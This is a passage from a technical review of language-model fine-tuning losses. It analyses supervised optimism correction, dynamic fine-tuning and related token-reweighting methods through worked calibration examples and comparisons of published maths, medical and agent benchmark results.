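Zhang and colleagues note that tokens with higher normalised Q-values, which are just the probabilities, get larger increases, and that the added loss keeps pushing a demonstrated token up after the SFT gradient has become small. This is correct for tokens the model has nearly learned, but they overlook the states where the model is confidently wrong, which is where an optimism correction ought to help most.

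The theoretical objective also includes an entropy bonus to keep the policy from becoming too deterministic. SOC's added term works against this bonus because a small step along the term's gradient never increases the entropy of the next-token distribution.

### A loss with no minimum

We can also write the SOC loss as

L = −log π(a\*|s) − λV(s)

Adding a constant c to every logit at state s doesn't change the probabilities but raises V(s) by c, so the loss falls by λc. With λ = 0.2, adding 100 to every logit lowers the loss by 20 without changing any answers, so a falling SOC loss is poor evidence that the model has learned anything.

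The SFT updates to the logits in a state sum to zero, so they leave the average logit unchanged. The SOC updates sum to λ, so they keep raising the average logit, and with it the constant that SFT leaves undetermined.

In the earlier example of repeated training on a single demonstration, SOC makes the model more confident than SFT does. Tokens A and B start at 0.50 each. Three SFT steps on A raise its probability to 0.87, and three SOC steps with λ = 0.2 raise it to 0.89. Under SFT, the gap between the logits grows more and more slowly, reaching about 5.3 after 100 steps, which gives A a probability of 0.995. Under SOC, the gap grows by at least 0.2 per step and reaches about 22 after 100 steps, so B's probability is less than one in a billion.

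### The 70–30 example

Now suppose demonstrators write A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time. We give each logit complete freedom and use plain gradient descent. With λ = 0.2, the average pushes are

A: 0.7 − 0.8π(A)

B: 0.3 − 0.8π(B)

The two pushes sum to 0.2, so they can't both be zero. The probabilities stop changing when each push is 0.1, which happens when A has a probability of 0.75 and B has 0.25. Both logits then keep rising at the same rate indefinitely. SFT would have settled at the demonstrators' 70–30 split, so in this example SOC makes an otherwise calibrated model overconfident.

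This is label smoothing with its sign reversed. Huang and colleagues used smoothing to move the target towards an even split, and SOC moves it the other way. If we ignore the common rise in the logits, the SOC gradient equals 1 − λ times the gradient for label smoothing with

β = −λ / (1 − λ)

At λ = 0.2 this is −0.25, and the smoothed target for A is 1.25 × 0.7 − 0.125 = 0.75. Tokens that never appear in the demonstrations don't affect the result, because their probabilities shrink towards zero.

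Rare answers can also disappear. If demonstrators give three good answers 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, then by the same calculation the third answer's probability falls towards zero and the other two end up at about 0.78 and 0.22.

*To Smooth or Not?* (2021) introduced the name "negative label smoothing" and found the technique more useful when many training labels are wrong. SOC could help in the same circumstances. Suppose the correct probability of A is 0.75, but random coin flips have replaced 20 per cent of the labels. A then appears in the data 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 = 70 per cent of the time, and SOC with λ = 0.2 recovers the correct 0.75. SOC could therefore work as a calibration method, but only if the labels contain noise of about the right kind and amount. Zhang and colleagues trained on solutions they had selected for being correct and complete, so there is little reason to expect such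 noise in their data.

Work on image classifiers has found related problems. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) points out that negative smoothing can put the target below 0 or above 1, which a softmax cannot output, so the gradient never vanishes and training can become unstable. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), in *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, used negative smoothing to make it harder to reconstruct people's faces from a face-recognition model. They started training without smoothing and introduced negative smoothing gradually to keep training stable.

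They also attribute the overconfidence of such models to the push on the correct class, which never stops. Their measurements are mixed. At a setting of −0.05, expected calibration error rose from 0.062 to 0.147 for one network and from 0.077 to 0.105 for another, but fell from 0.187 to 0.153 for a third. Accuracy fell by about 3 points in all three. This is weak evidence about language models, but it is a reason to measure the effect rather than infer it from the algebra.

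### What changes in a real network

A real model can't adjust the logits of each state separately. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) uses the fact that the average logit equals the dot product of the average output embedding and the final hidden state. A model can raise all its logits at once by enlarging the average embedding or by turning its hidden states towards it. Most architectures normalise the final hidden state, which limits how much turning it can raise the logits. Short training runs and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, limit the growth of the average embedding. So SOC pushes the logits of a fine-tuned model upwards, but they won't grow without bound.

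Developers usually want the opposite, and many add a term called z-loss, which penalises the square of V(s), because large logits cause rounding errors. Stollenwerk and colleagues repeat an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. Rounding the largest down to 128 lowers its probability from 0.142 to 0.091. The training recipe in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, adds 10⁻⁴ · V(s)² for this reason. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, shows that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the ordinary loss and its gradient unchanged but changes the z-loss gradient. Such a shift changes SOC's added term but not that term's gradient, so the upward pressure stays the same however large the logits become.

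The distortion in the 70–30 example depends on what stops the upward drift in V(s). When the two terms are combined, with λ = 0.2 and the OLMo penalty, the upward and downward pressures on V(s) balance at 1,000. Their contributions to the gradient then cancel for every token, leaving only the SFT gradient, and A settles at 0.70. If the architecture instead keeps the average logit at zero, the drift stops but A still ends at 0.75.

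SOC's resting point can also depend on the optimiser. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step using its past gradients. Kim notes that one can't in general isolate the step due to an auxiliary loss under such an optimiser, because it transforms the total gradient. As a crude approximation, suppose every logit moves by a fixed amount in the direction of its average push. In the 70–30 example, both pushes are positive whenever A's probability is between 0.625 and 0.875. Both logits then rise at the same speed and the split doesn't change, so a model that starts at 0.70 stays there. Plain SFT has a minimum at 0.70 whichever optimiser we use, but SOC has no minimum to fix its resting point.

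The figure of 0.75 is thus not a forecast for a fine-tuned Qwen model. But at the logits, the added gradient still favours tokens in proportion to their current probability and contains no information about which of them is correct. Shared parameters can change the size of the resulting shift, and sometimes its direction, but they don't add that information.

### The contraction theorem

Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason for expecting SOC to improve the values. Their theorem states that if all values are positive and the learning rate α is between 0 and 1, one training step with the added loss can't increase the gap between the values of neighbouring states:

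|V′(s_t) − V′(s_{t+1})| ≤ |V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})|

The proof in the appendix uses a different loss from the main text. It minimises −log V(s), which gives the update V′ = V + α/V and so raises small values more than large ones. The loss in the main text is −log Σ_a exp Q(s,a), which equals −V(s). If we treat V as a number we can adjust directly, as the proof does, this loss gives the update V′ = V + α, which raises every value by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

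Even for −log V(s), the stated conditions aren't enough. With a learning rate of 1, the update changes neighbouring values of 0.1 and 0.2 to 10.1 and 5.2, so the gap grows from 0.1 to 4.9. The inequality holds only if the learning rate is at most twice the product of the two values, which here is 0.04.

And V isn't a number that training adjusts directly. A gradient step changes the logits, and V changes as a result. With free logits and a small learning rate η, the added term raises V(s) by approximately

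ηλ Σ_a π(a|s)²

A state's value increases most where the model is most certain. Suppose one state has a value of 2.0 and token probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, while the next has a value of 1.9 and three equally likely tokens. With ηλ = 0.2, the values rise by about 0.19 and 0.07, and the gap between them more than doubles, from 0.10 to about 0.23. The gap would shrink if the more certain state had the lower value, but the method does not ensure this.

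This calculation leaves out the SFT part of the step, which can outweigh the added term. In the state where the demonstrated token started at 0.1, the full SOC step lowers V by 0.15, compared with 0.23 under SFT. SOC thus doesn't always raise the value of a demonstrated state.

The goal of equal values is itself questionable. Zhang and colleagues reason that if only the end of an answer earns a reward, all earlier states on a correct path should have the same value. That holds for ordinary values, where the policy simply maximises reward. For the soft values used everywhere else in their argument, a reward of zero gives Q(s,a) = V(s′), and so

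V(s) − V(s′) = −log π(a|s)

The two values are equal only if the token has a probability of 1. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the correct gap between them is 0.69. Under this equation, training the gaps to zero would train the model to be certain of every token it imitates.

Smaller gaps alone would not help beam search either, because adding a constant to all of a state's logits changes V but not the token probabilities that the search uses. SOC can affect the search only by changing those probabilities.

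### Accuracy with and without beam search

The experiments used two training sets and the three pretrained Qwen models from the earlier beam search results. The larger set has 10,300 worked solutions from STEP-DPO-10K, a collection of preferred and rejected solutions from which Zhang and colleagues kept only the preferred ones. The smaller has 2,800 solutions to the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. They fine-tuned each model on each set with and without SOC, then tested it with greedy decoding and with five beams. These are the accuracies after training on the larger set:

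| Model and test | SFT, greedy | SFT, beam | SOC, greedy | SOC, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 64.6% | 69.1% | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| 1.5B, GAOKAO-EN | 22.3% | 23.9% | 23.4% | 27.3% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 81.7% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 54.4% |
| 3B, GAOKAO-EN | 46.5% | 34.8% | 43.9% | 46.5% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 87.3% | 54.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |
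| 7B, MATH-500 | 56.0% | 41.4% | 53.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B, GAOKAO-EN | 51.9% | 28.6% | 49.1% | 51.4% |

SOC improved beam search in every row and in all nine comparisons on the smaller training set. The 7B model gained 33.2 points on GSM8K, 19.0 on MATH-500 and 22.8 on GAOKAO-EN.

But most of SOC's 33.2-point gain on GSM8K only makes up for accuracy lost to beam search. The plain SFT model scores 54.7 per cent with beam search and 87.3 per cent with greedy decoding, so a developer would just switch beam search off. SOC with beam search improves on that greedy score, the best result available without SOC, by only 0.6 points. On GAOKAO-EN, it falls slightly short of plain greedy decoding.

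MATH-500 is the best evidence for something more. The 7B model with SOC and beam search solved 302 of the 500 problems, 22 more than the SFT model did with greedy decoding, and the 3B model gained 24 in the same comparison. These differences are large enough to be interesting, but the paper doesn't report the learning rate, the number of epochs, or results from repeated runs with different random seeds, so it's hard to tell how stable they are.

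A fairer overall comparison is between SOC with beam search and SFT with whichever of the two decoding methods worked better for it. On average, SOC scores 1.8 points higher with the larger training set and 1.9 points lower with the smaller one. Choosing the better SFT score after seeing the test results slightly favours SFT, but SOC's benefit clearly depends on the training data.

The worst case is the 3B model trained on the smaller set. SOC raised its beam search accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5 to 75.4 per cent but lowered its greedy accuracy from 76.3 to 69.4. Its greedy accuracy also dropped by 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 9.6 on GAOKAO-EN. Across all 18 comparisons, greedy accuracy fell in 12, rose in 5 and stayed the same in 1. If SOC corrected errors in what the model had learned, we would expect greedy accuracy to improve at least a little too.

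Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of beams for the 7B model. SOC beat both the pretrained and the SFT model at every beam width they tried on GSM8K and MATH-500, so its advantage isn't limited to five beams.

### How sharper probabilities can help the search

SOC could improve beam search while making the probabilities less accurate. In the Canberra tree, the search returns "Sydney" because three wordings split the probability of "The". Suppose the tree's probabilities match the demonstrations, and we train with SOC until the token probabilities in each state stop changing, again with free logits and plain gradient descent.

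| λ | Probability of "The capital is Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Beam search returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 | "Sydney" |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.38 | "Sydney" |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | "The capital is Canberra" |

With a large enough λ, SOC concentrates the probability on one wording of the majority answer, and the search finds it. The model now matches the demonstrators less closely, because it names Canberra 70 per cent of the time and they did so 60 per cent of the time. The majority was right in this example, but if most demonstrators had written "Sydney", sharpening would have reinforced the mistake.

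This account explains the fall in greedy accuracy better than a correction of inflated values does, but the published results can't confirm it. On MATH-500, beam search with the 7B SOC model still scores 7 points higher than greedy decoding, so SOC doesn't merely force the two methods to agree. To isolate the cause, researchers could train the same models with negative label smoothing at the matching setting. If beam search recovered just as well, the explanation wouldn't need the soft value. They should also try length-normalised beam search on the plain SFT models, since it needs no extra training and might remove much of the damage.

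### The missing calibration test

Zhang and colleagues describe boosting confidence in demonstrated answers, and their paper is subtitled "Be Confident When LLMs Are Sure". Accuracy doesn't measure whether that confidence is justified, and the paper reports no calibration measure. The simplest test would be to compare expected calibration error and AUROC for the SFT and SOC models on the same questions.

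SOC might make repeated sampling less useful, even where it makes beam search more accurate. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that, after ordinary SFT on MATH, only some of a model's highly confident answers were correct. As training continued, the model became less likely to solve a problem at least once in a large number of attempts. The paper attributes this to overconfidence, because a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer keeps repeating it. The paper proposes limiting confidence during training, whereas SOC pushes confidence up. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

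Independent evidence about SOC is equally limited, and no replication appears to have been published. Dalal and colleagues cite the paper as establishing that over-optimistic Q-functions degrade beam search, and they consider its diagnosis consistent with their own theory. But they didn't train any model with the SOC loss. Their gains came from a process reward model, which provides information about correctness that SOC's added term lacks.

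## What happens when tokens are reweighted by their probability?

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's SFT loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. Training then depends mostly on tokens that the model already gives high probability. This makes the model's predictions more certain, as supervised optimism correction usually does. DFT raises maths scores a lot when researchers sample answers at random, but it often does worse than SFT when the demonstrations contain facts or behaviour that are new to the model.

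### From log-probability to probability

*On the Generalization of SFT*, the ICLR 2026 paper that introduced DFT, defines the loss as

L = −Σ_t sg[π(y_t|s_t)] · log π(y_t|s_t)

where sg, short for "stop gradient", tells the software to treat the factor as a constant. Without it, gradient descent on −π log π would lower the probability of every demonstrated token that starts below 1/e, or about 0.37.

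Since π ∇log π = ∇π, the gradient of the DFT loss is

∇L = −Σ_t ∇π(y_t|s_t)

So DFT maximises the sum of the demonstrated tokens' probabilities, whereas SFT maximises the sum of their log-probabilities. The sum of probabilities is also the total expected reward in the earlier one-step problems, where the model earns 1 for matching the demonstrated token. DFT therefore follows the policy gradient for that reward. *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025) derives the same result from the importance-sampling identity, because DFT's factor of π cancels the 1/π.

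DFT is therefore closer to reinforcement learning than SFT is, although its prefixes still come from the dataset. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, weighting each token by its own probability raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five maths tests to 31.58 per cent, whereas weighting each whole answer by its probability left it at 15.75 per cent, about the same as before training.

With a step of size 1, SFT raises the logit of a demonstrated token with probability p by 1 − p, and DFT raises it by p(1 − p).

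| Probability of the demonstrated token | SFT push | DFT push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

SFT and DFT make almost the same update when the model already gives a demonstrated token a probability near 1, but when that probability is 0.001, DFT's update is 1,000 times smaller. With only two possible tokens and freely adjustable logits, SFT takes 4 steps to raise the demonstrated token's probability from 0.001 to above 0.5, while DFT takes about 500.

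### The 70–30 split under DFT

When the training data splits 70–30 between answers A and B, SFT teaches the model to reproduce that split. DFT instead maximises the exact-match reward, which is highest when the model always answers A. Because this objective is not a proper scoring rule, the model ends up certain of A even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If A and B are the correct answers to questions the model can't tell apart, it will be 100 per cent confident but 70 per cent accurate, an expected calibration error of 0.30.

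*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each round of training reaches the optimum for its current weights, the probability of the most common token in the data approaches 1. For A and B, each round multiplies the odds of A against B by 7/3, so from an even split, A's probability rises to 0.70, 0.84, 0.93 and 0.97 over the first four rounds.

Real training takes small steps, which can preserve the model's original preference for a long time. If A starts at 0.001 in the same example, DFT needs more than 1,200 steps of size 1 to bring it to 0.5. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) saw a similar effect in *PriFT*, where they trained a Llama 2 model with DFT on medical questions. They sorted the tokens of 64 held-out answers into five groups by the probability each token had before training. DFT pushed probabilities in the top groups close to 1 and those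 in the bottom groups towards 0. SFT had the same effect, but it was weaker.

Hu and colleagues also tracked the models' next-token distributions during training and found that, under DFT, entropy fell sharply, the probability of the top token rose quickly, and the model moved further from its starting point than under SFT. *On the Generalization of SFT* found that DFT left more training tokens with probabilities near 0 and more with probabilities near 1. The least likely tokens were mostly function words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. In a single worked problem in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026), however, DFT and SFT both raised the probability of most demonstrated tokens.

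Nobody appears to have published an expected calibration error for DFT. *On the Generalization of SFT* credits the method with "better stability and calibration" but doesn't measure calibration. The objective and the entropy measurements both suggest that DFT makes models overconfident.

### How much of the gain is sharpening?

The main experiments trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests, over 16 sampled answers per question.

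| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92% | 18.01% | 31.58% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25% | 23.62% | 37.15% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64% | 9.82% | 18.15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00% | 6.33% | 11.02% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.19% | 3.24% | 4.65% |

The researchers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and so favours a sharp model. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being an error that ruins the solution. The solution then has a 13 per cent chance of avoiding such errors. If sharpening halves the error rate per token, that chance rises to 37 per cent, although the model has learned no mathematics. Greedy decoding would remove most of these errors from either model without any training.

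Gan and colleagues evaluated the same methods on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found a much smaller advantage. In each cell below, the first score comes from *On the Generalization of SFT* and the second from Gan and colleagues. The two papers may have used different MATH problems, since *On the Generalization of SFT* used a subset of 500.

| Test | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.7%, 46.5% | 43.8%, 60.7% | 64.9%, 64.4% |
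| AMC 2023 | 19.4%, 30.2% | 18.8%, 31.3% | 38.1%, 36.4% |
| Minerva Math | 8.5%, 10.5% | 13.0%, 24.0% | 20.9%, 23.8% |

The DFT scores are nearly the same in both evaluations, but the other scores are much higher in Gan and colleagues' evaluation. Less random sampling there would produce this pattern, because it helps a model with spread-out probabilities and hardly affects one that already puts nearly all its probability on one token. Different prompts or training settings could also explain it.

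Another experiment in *On the Generalization of SFT* used only answers that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had written itself. The researchers sampled four per question and kept about 140,000 correct ones. SFT on these answers scored 23.97 per cent and DFT scored 35.43 per cent. Online training with GRPO scored 32.00 per cent. Since the model could already produce these solutions, DFT probably helped by making it produce them more reliably.

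Sharpening should also make repeated attempts less useful, since they become more alike. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues tested this indirectly on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by taking the token weights from a frozen copy of the starting model. This one change to DFT raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.76 points. According to Hu and colleagues' analysis, frozen weights give each token a fixed target probability, proportional to its frequency in the data times its starting probability. With the 70–30 data, a model that starts with A's probability at 0.5 ends at 0.70, and one that starts at 0.2 ends at 0.37.

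Sharpening may not explain every gain. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score from 62.2 to 54.9 per cent, while DFT raised it to 67.7. DFT may have avoided overwriting skills the model already had. To separate this effect from sharpening, researchers would need to test the same trained models with greedy decoding and at several temperatures.

### Other ways to weight or limit the update

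*Importance-weighted SFT.* Qin and Springenberg proposed this method to keep their lower bound on expected reward tight as the model moves away from the reference policy. It multiplies the loss of a whole answer τ by a ratio:

L = −(q(τ)/π_ref(τ)) · log π(τ)

The developer chooses the auxiliary distribution q. If q is a fresh copy of the current model and π_ref produced the data, the ratio makes the update an exact policy gradient. When A and B are both correct, this gradient is zero and the model keeps its initial split between them. DFT omits the division by π_ref, so A's greater frequency acts as a greater reward.

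The division goes wrong if π_ref didn't produce the data. Suppose demonstrators wrote the 70–30 data, but the developer uses the starting model as the reference, and that model assigns probability 0.8 to A and 0.2 to B. The effective rewards are then 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 for A and 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 for B. Unless the developer caps the weights, the trained model will always answer B, the less common answer.

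*On the Generalization of SFT* compared importance weighting with DFT after one epoch of training. Importance weighting averaged 30.28 per cent on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, slightly below DFT, and 39.60 per cent on the 7B model, slightly above it. On Llama 3.2 3B it scored 2.26 per cent, lower than plain SFT.

*Anchored SFT.* Zhu and colleagues add a penalty to DFT for drifting from the starting model:

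L = L_DFT + λ · KL(π_start ‖ π)

They set λ to 0.05. In the 70–30 example, a model that starts from an even split now ends with A at 0.94 instead of 1. The penalty keeps B possible but doesn't restore calibration.

The anchor made a large difference on medical questions, where Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples. Average accuracy was 31.4 per cent before training, 33.4 after SFT, 29.2 after DFT and 42.0 after anchored SFT. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SFT gave only 31.0 per cent, so the anchor alone doesn't explain the gain. With 100,000 examples, DFT reached 38.1 per cent and overtook SFT, perhaps because the longer training gave the probabilities of unlikely tokens time to rise. On maths, anchored SFT beat DFT with 10,000 and 100,000 examples but fell slightly behind it with 30,000.

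The ranking also changes with the model. In Gan and colleagues' experiments, anchored SFT averaged 43.6 per cent on six maths tests with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, below both SFT (46.8) and DFT (49.7). With the 7B model, it averaged 58.5 per cent, above both.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that DFT gives a tighter lower bound on expected reward than SFT, but they compare the bounds without their additive constants. Their proof therefore shows only that the average log-probability of the answers is higher when the more probable ones get more weight, which implies nothing about reward.

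*Proximal SFT.* This method borrows its limit on each update from proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* maximises

min( u, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) ), with u = π(y_t|s_t) / π_old(y_t|s_t)

where π_old is a recent copy of the model and clip keeps u within the given range. With ε = 0.28, a token stops contributing once its probability has risen by 28 per cent, until the next copy replaces π_old. Raising a token from 0.001 to 0.5 therefore takes roughly 26 rounds. A token that starts at 0.9 never reaches the limit. The 70–30 split remains a resting point, because dividing by π_old cancels the factor of π that drives DFT to certainty.

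Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.0 per cent on maths after proximal SFT, compared with 48.0 after SFT and 38.0 before training. On seven tests outside maths, it averaged 61.3 per cent after proximal SFT, compared with 57.9 after SFT and 59.9 before training. About four fifths of proximal SFT's lead outside maths came from one test of instruction following, where the model's score fell from 73.9 to 54.4 per cent after SFT but only to 73.0 after proximal SFT. Entropy also declined more smoothly under proximal SFT than under SFT, which left more variety for later reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model that started from proximal SFT averaged 53.3 per cent on maths, compared with 52.4 for the one that started from SFT.

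*One-token rollout.* Ming and colleagues published this method in 2025. As Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe it, the model samples tokens at each demonstrated prefix and earns a reward for a match and a penalty for anything else. This brings some of the model's own choices into training without generating whole answers. If a match earns 1 and every other token costs a fixed amount b, the expected reward is

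π(y_t|s_t) − b(1 − π(y_t|s_t)) = (1 + b)π(y_t|s_t) − b

The expected gradient of one-token rollout with fixed rewards is (1 + b) times DFT's. It would therefore push the model in the same direction as DFT on average, but sampling would add noise.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to reduce forgetting caused by "confident conflicts", in which the model gives one token high probability but the demonstration has another. It weights each token's loss by the entropy of the model's K most probable tokens, divided by log K so that the weight lies between 0 and 1. The update is therefore small where the model is confident and close to the full SFT update where it is uncertain.

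The entropy weight depends on the state but not on which token the demonstrator wrote. In the 70–30 example, it scales the pushes from A and B by the same factor, so the resting point stays at 0.70. If the logits can be adjusted freely, entropy weighting changes how fast the model learns in each state but, unlike DFT, doesn't change the probabilities it settles on.

### When log loss does better

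Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied when probability-based losses beat log loss, using 8 models and 27 benchmarks in 7 domains. One of their losses is −p, which has the same gradient as DFT. Another is −p¹⁰, which weights a token's SFT gradient by 10p¹⁰. The weight is 3.5 at a probability of 0.9 but only 0.01 at 0.5, so tokens have almost no effect on training unless the model already gives them a high probability.

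They found that these losses consistently worked better than log loss where the model was already strong in the domain. Log loss worked better where the model was weak, and no loss was consistently best in between. An unlikely token is more often an odd choice of words or a mistake when the model is strong in the domain, and more often something the model needs to learn when it is weak.

This limit appeared in the original DFT experiments on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 per cent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14. If a model doesn't know a fact, it gives the correct name or date a low probability, so DFT nearly removes its tokens from the loss.

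In a medical experiment, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 questions, each time using only half the answer tokens. They chose these tokens with a frozen copy of the starting model.

| Tokens in the loss | Average accuracy on three medical tests |
|---|---|
| No training | 31.40% |
| All tokens, equal weights (SFT) | 33.37% |
| More probable half | 30.59% |
| Less probable half | 35.68% |
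| All tokens, weighted by starting probability | 35.81% |

The model learned more from the less probable half of the tokens than from the full dataset, as we would expect if that half contained the new medical knowledge. Yet giving those tokens lower weights worked equally well. A rule that always favors likely tokens, or always favors unlikely ones, therefore doesn't fit both results.

### Updates that no weight can reverse

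In September 2026, Li, He and colleagues objected to the whole family of methods. With a weight w of zero or more, the step on the logits is

w · (one-hot vector for the demonstrated token − π)

A large w enlarges the SFT update and a w of zero cancels it, but no allowed value reverses it. If a demonstration contains an error that the model has already learned, reweighting the erroneous token can stop it from reinforcing the error but can't directly undo what the model has learned. Li, He and colleagues call this a local result. Other demonstrations can still undo the error by changing the shared parameters.

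Their method, SCALE, starts with ordinary SFT through an adapter, a small set of added weights. It then freezes the adapter and the original model and learns a multiplier λ for the adapter's contribution at each position in each part of the network:

output = Wh + λ · ΔWh

Here h is the input to that part of the network, W holds the original weights, and ΔW is the change that SFT made. A multiplier between 0 and 1 weakens the change, a negative one reverses it, and one above 1 strengthens it. SCALE trains the multipliers only by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions. The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests.

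| Model | SFT | Entropy-adaptive | DFT | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.47% | 14.40% | 32.81% | 37.84% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.93% | 22.73% | 37.52% | 43.60% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.00% | 19.75% | 34.66% | 36.57% |

SCALE's margins over DFT are 5.03, 6.08 and 1.91 points. These margins are optimistic because Li, He and colleagues tried 42 ranges for the multipliers and reported the one that scored best on the test benchmarks.

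The results are also some of the best evidence that sharpening accounts for much of DFT's gain. SCALE's second stage lowers entropy without using any information about which answers are correct, yet it more than doubled the smallest model's score. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, which doesn't drive the 70–30 split to certainty, scored about the same as SFT.

Lowering entropy helps only if the model already favours correct answers. Li, He and colleagues show this for a choice between a correct and an incorrect answer, where minimising entropy strengthens helpful changes if the model favours the correct one and harmful changes otherwise. Supervised optimism correction has the same weakness. Sharpening with DFT didn't reliably help on code. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 40.0 per cent with DFT and 45.7 per cent with plain SFT.

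### Agent data

An agent's training record interleaves reasoning, actions such as running a command, and the results of those actions. In *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 such records and tested it on 89 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark that involves fixing real software bugs. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. The model solved 54 tasks before training, 59 after SFT and only 40 after DFT.

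Li, Liang and colleagues show an example in which the most probable tokens are filler words and fixed parts of the command format. DFT gives these tokens the most weight, although they contain almost no information about what to do next. The unlikely tokens include both stylistic choices and the key decisions, so reducing their weight suppresses both. Sharpening could also have contributed to the decline, since three nearly identical attempts are only slightly more useful than one.

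Their own method, privilege-guided SFT (PG-SFT), gives one weight to each turn, a stretch of reasoning together with the action that follows it. A frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of every demonstrated token twice, once normally (b) and once with a hint that reveals the turn's action (s). The weight is the share of the possible improvement that the hint delivers:

α = Σ max(s − b, 0) / Σ (1 − b)

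For example, if a turn has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the hint raises both to 0.7, then α = (0.5 + 0.1)/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.5. The training target gives weight α to the demonstrated token and weight 1 − α to the starting model's distribution, so the two tokens' target probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Software tasks, of 89 | Science questions, of 198 | Tool use, of 200 | Programming, of 120 |
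|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 |
| SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 |
| Proximal SFT | 53 | 142 | 112 | 63 |
| PG-SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 |
| Same mixture with α fixed at 0.35 | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 |

PG-SFT matched SFT on the software tasks and lost almost nothing elsewhere. The last row shows the result of applying PG-SFT's average weight to every turn. This constant weight kept the model just as close to its starting point, but the model solved nine fewer software tasks, so the choice of turns seems to matter. However, the constant weight did better than PG-SFT on the programming test, and the study covers few training runs.

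A second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, solved 18 software tasks before training, 27 after PG-SFT and 31 after SFT. PG-SFT produced a smaller gain than SFT but did much less damage to the model's tool use.

### Which unlikely tokens should count?

Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.95 as the capital of Australia, "Canberra" 0.03 and "Melbourne" 0.02. The demonstration has "Canberra". The table shows how strongly each method weights this correction, and where each method ends in the 70–30 example when it starts from an even split.

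| Method | Initial weight on "Canberra" | Final probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 0.70 |
| DFT | 0.03 | 1 |
| Anchored SFT, λ = 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| DFT with frozen starting weights | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Proximal SFT | 1, until the probability passes 0.038 | 0.70 |
| Entropy-adaptive, K = 3 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

If the cities are reversed, the model gives "Canberra" 0.95, and a careless demonstrator has written "Sydney", which has 0.03. Every weight in the table stays the same, but we want the model to learn from the demonstration in the first case and ignore it in the second. No formula that uses only the model's current probabilities can distinguish the two cases.

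The methods therefore rely on a guess about which case is more common. DFT's guess is reasonable when a maths model learns from a large, uneven collection of solutions to problems it can often solve already. It's a poor guess for facts the model doesn't know and for unfamiliar agent formats. Researchers disagree about how to weight confident conflicts. Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning gives them less weight, whereas the method in *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) gives them more, according to Yu and colleagues' survey. Wen and colleagues also depart from DFT by giving the most weight to problems the model fails.

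Outside information can replace some of the guessing. Hu and colleagues weight each token by the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives it after seeing the correct final answer. By Bayes' rule, this equals the ordinary starting probability multiplied by

p(answer | text including the token) / p(answer | text before the token)

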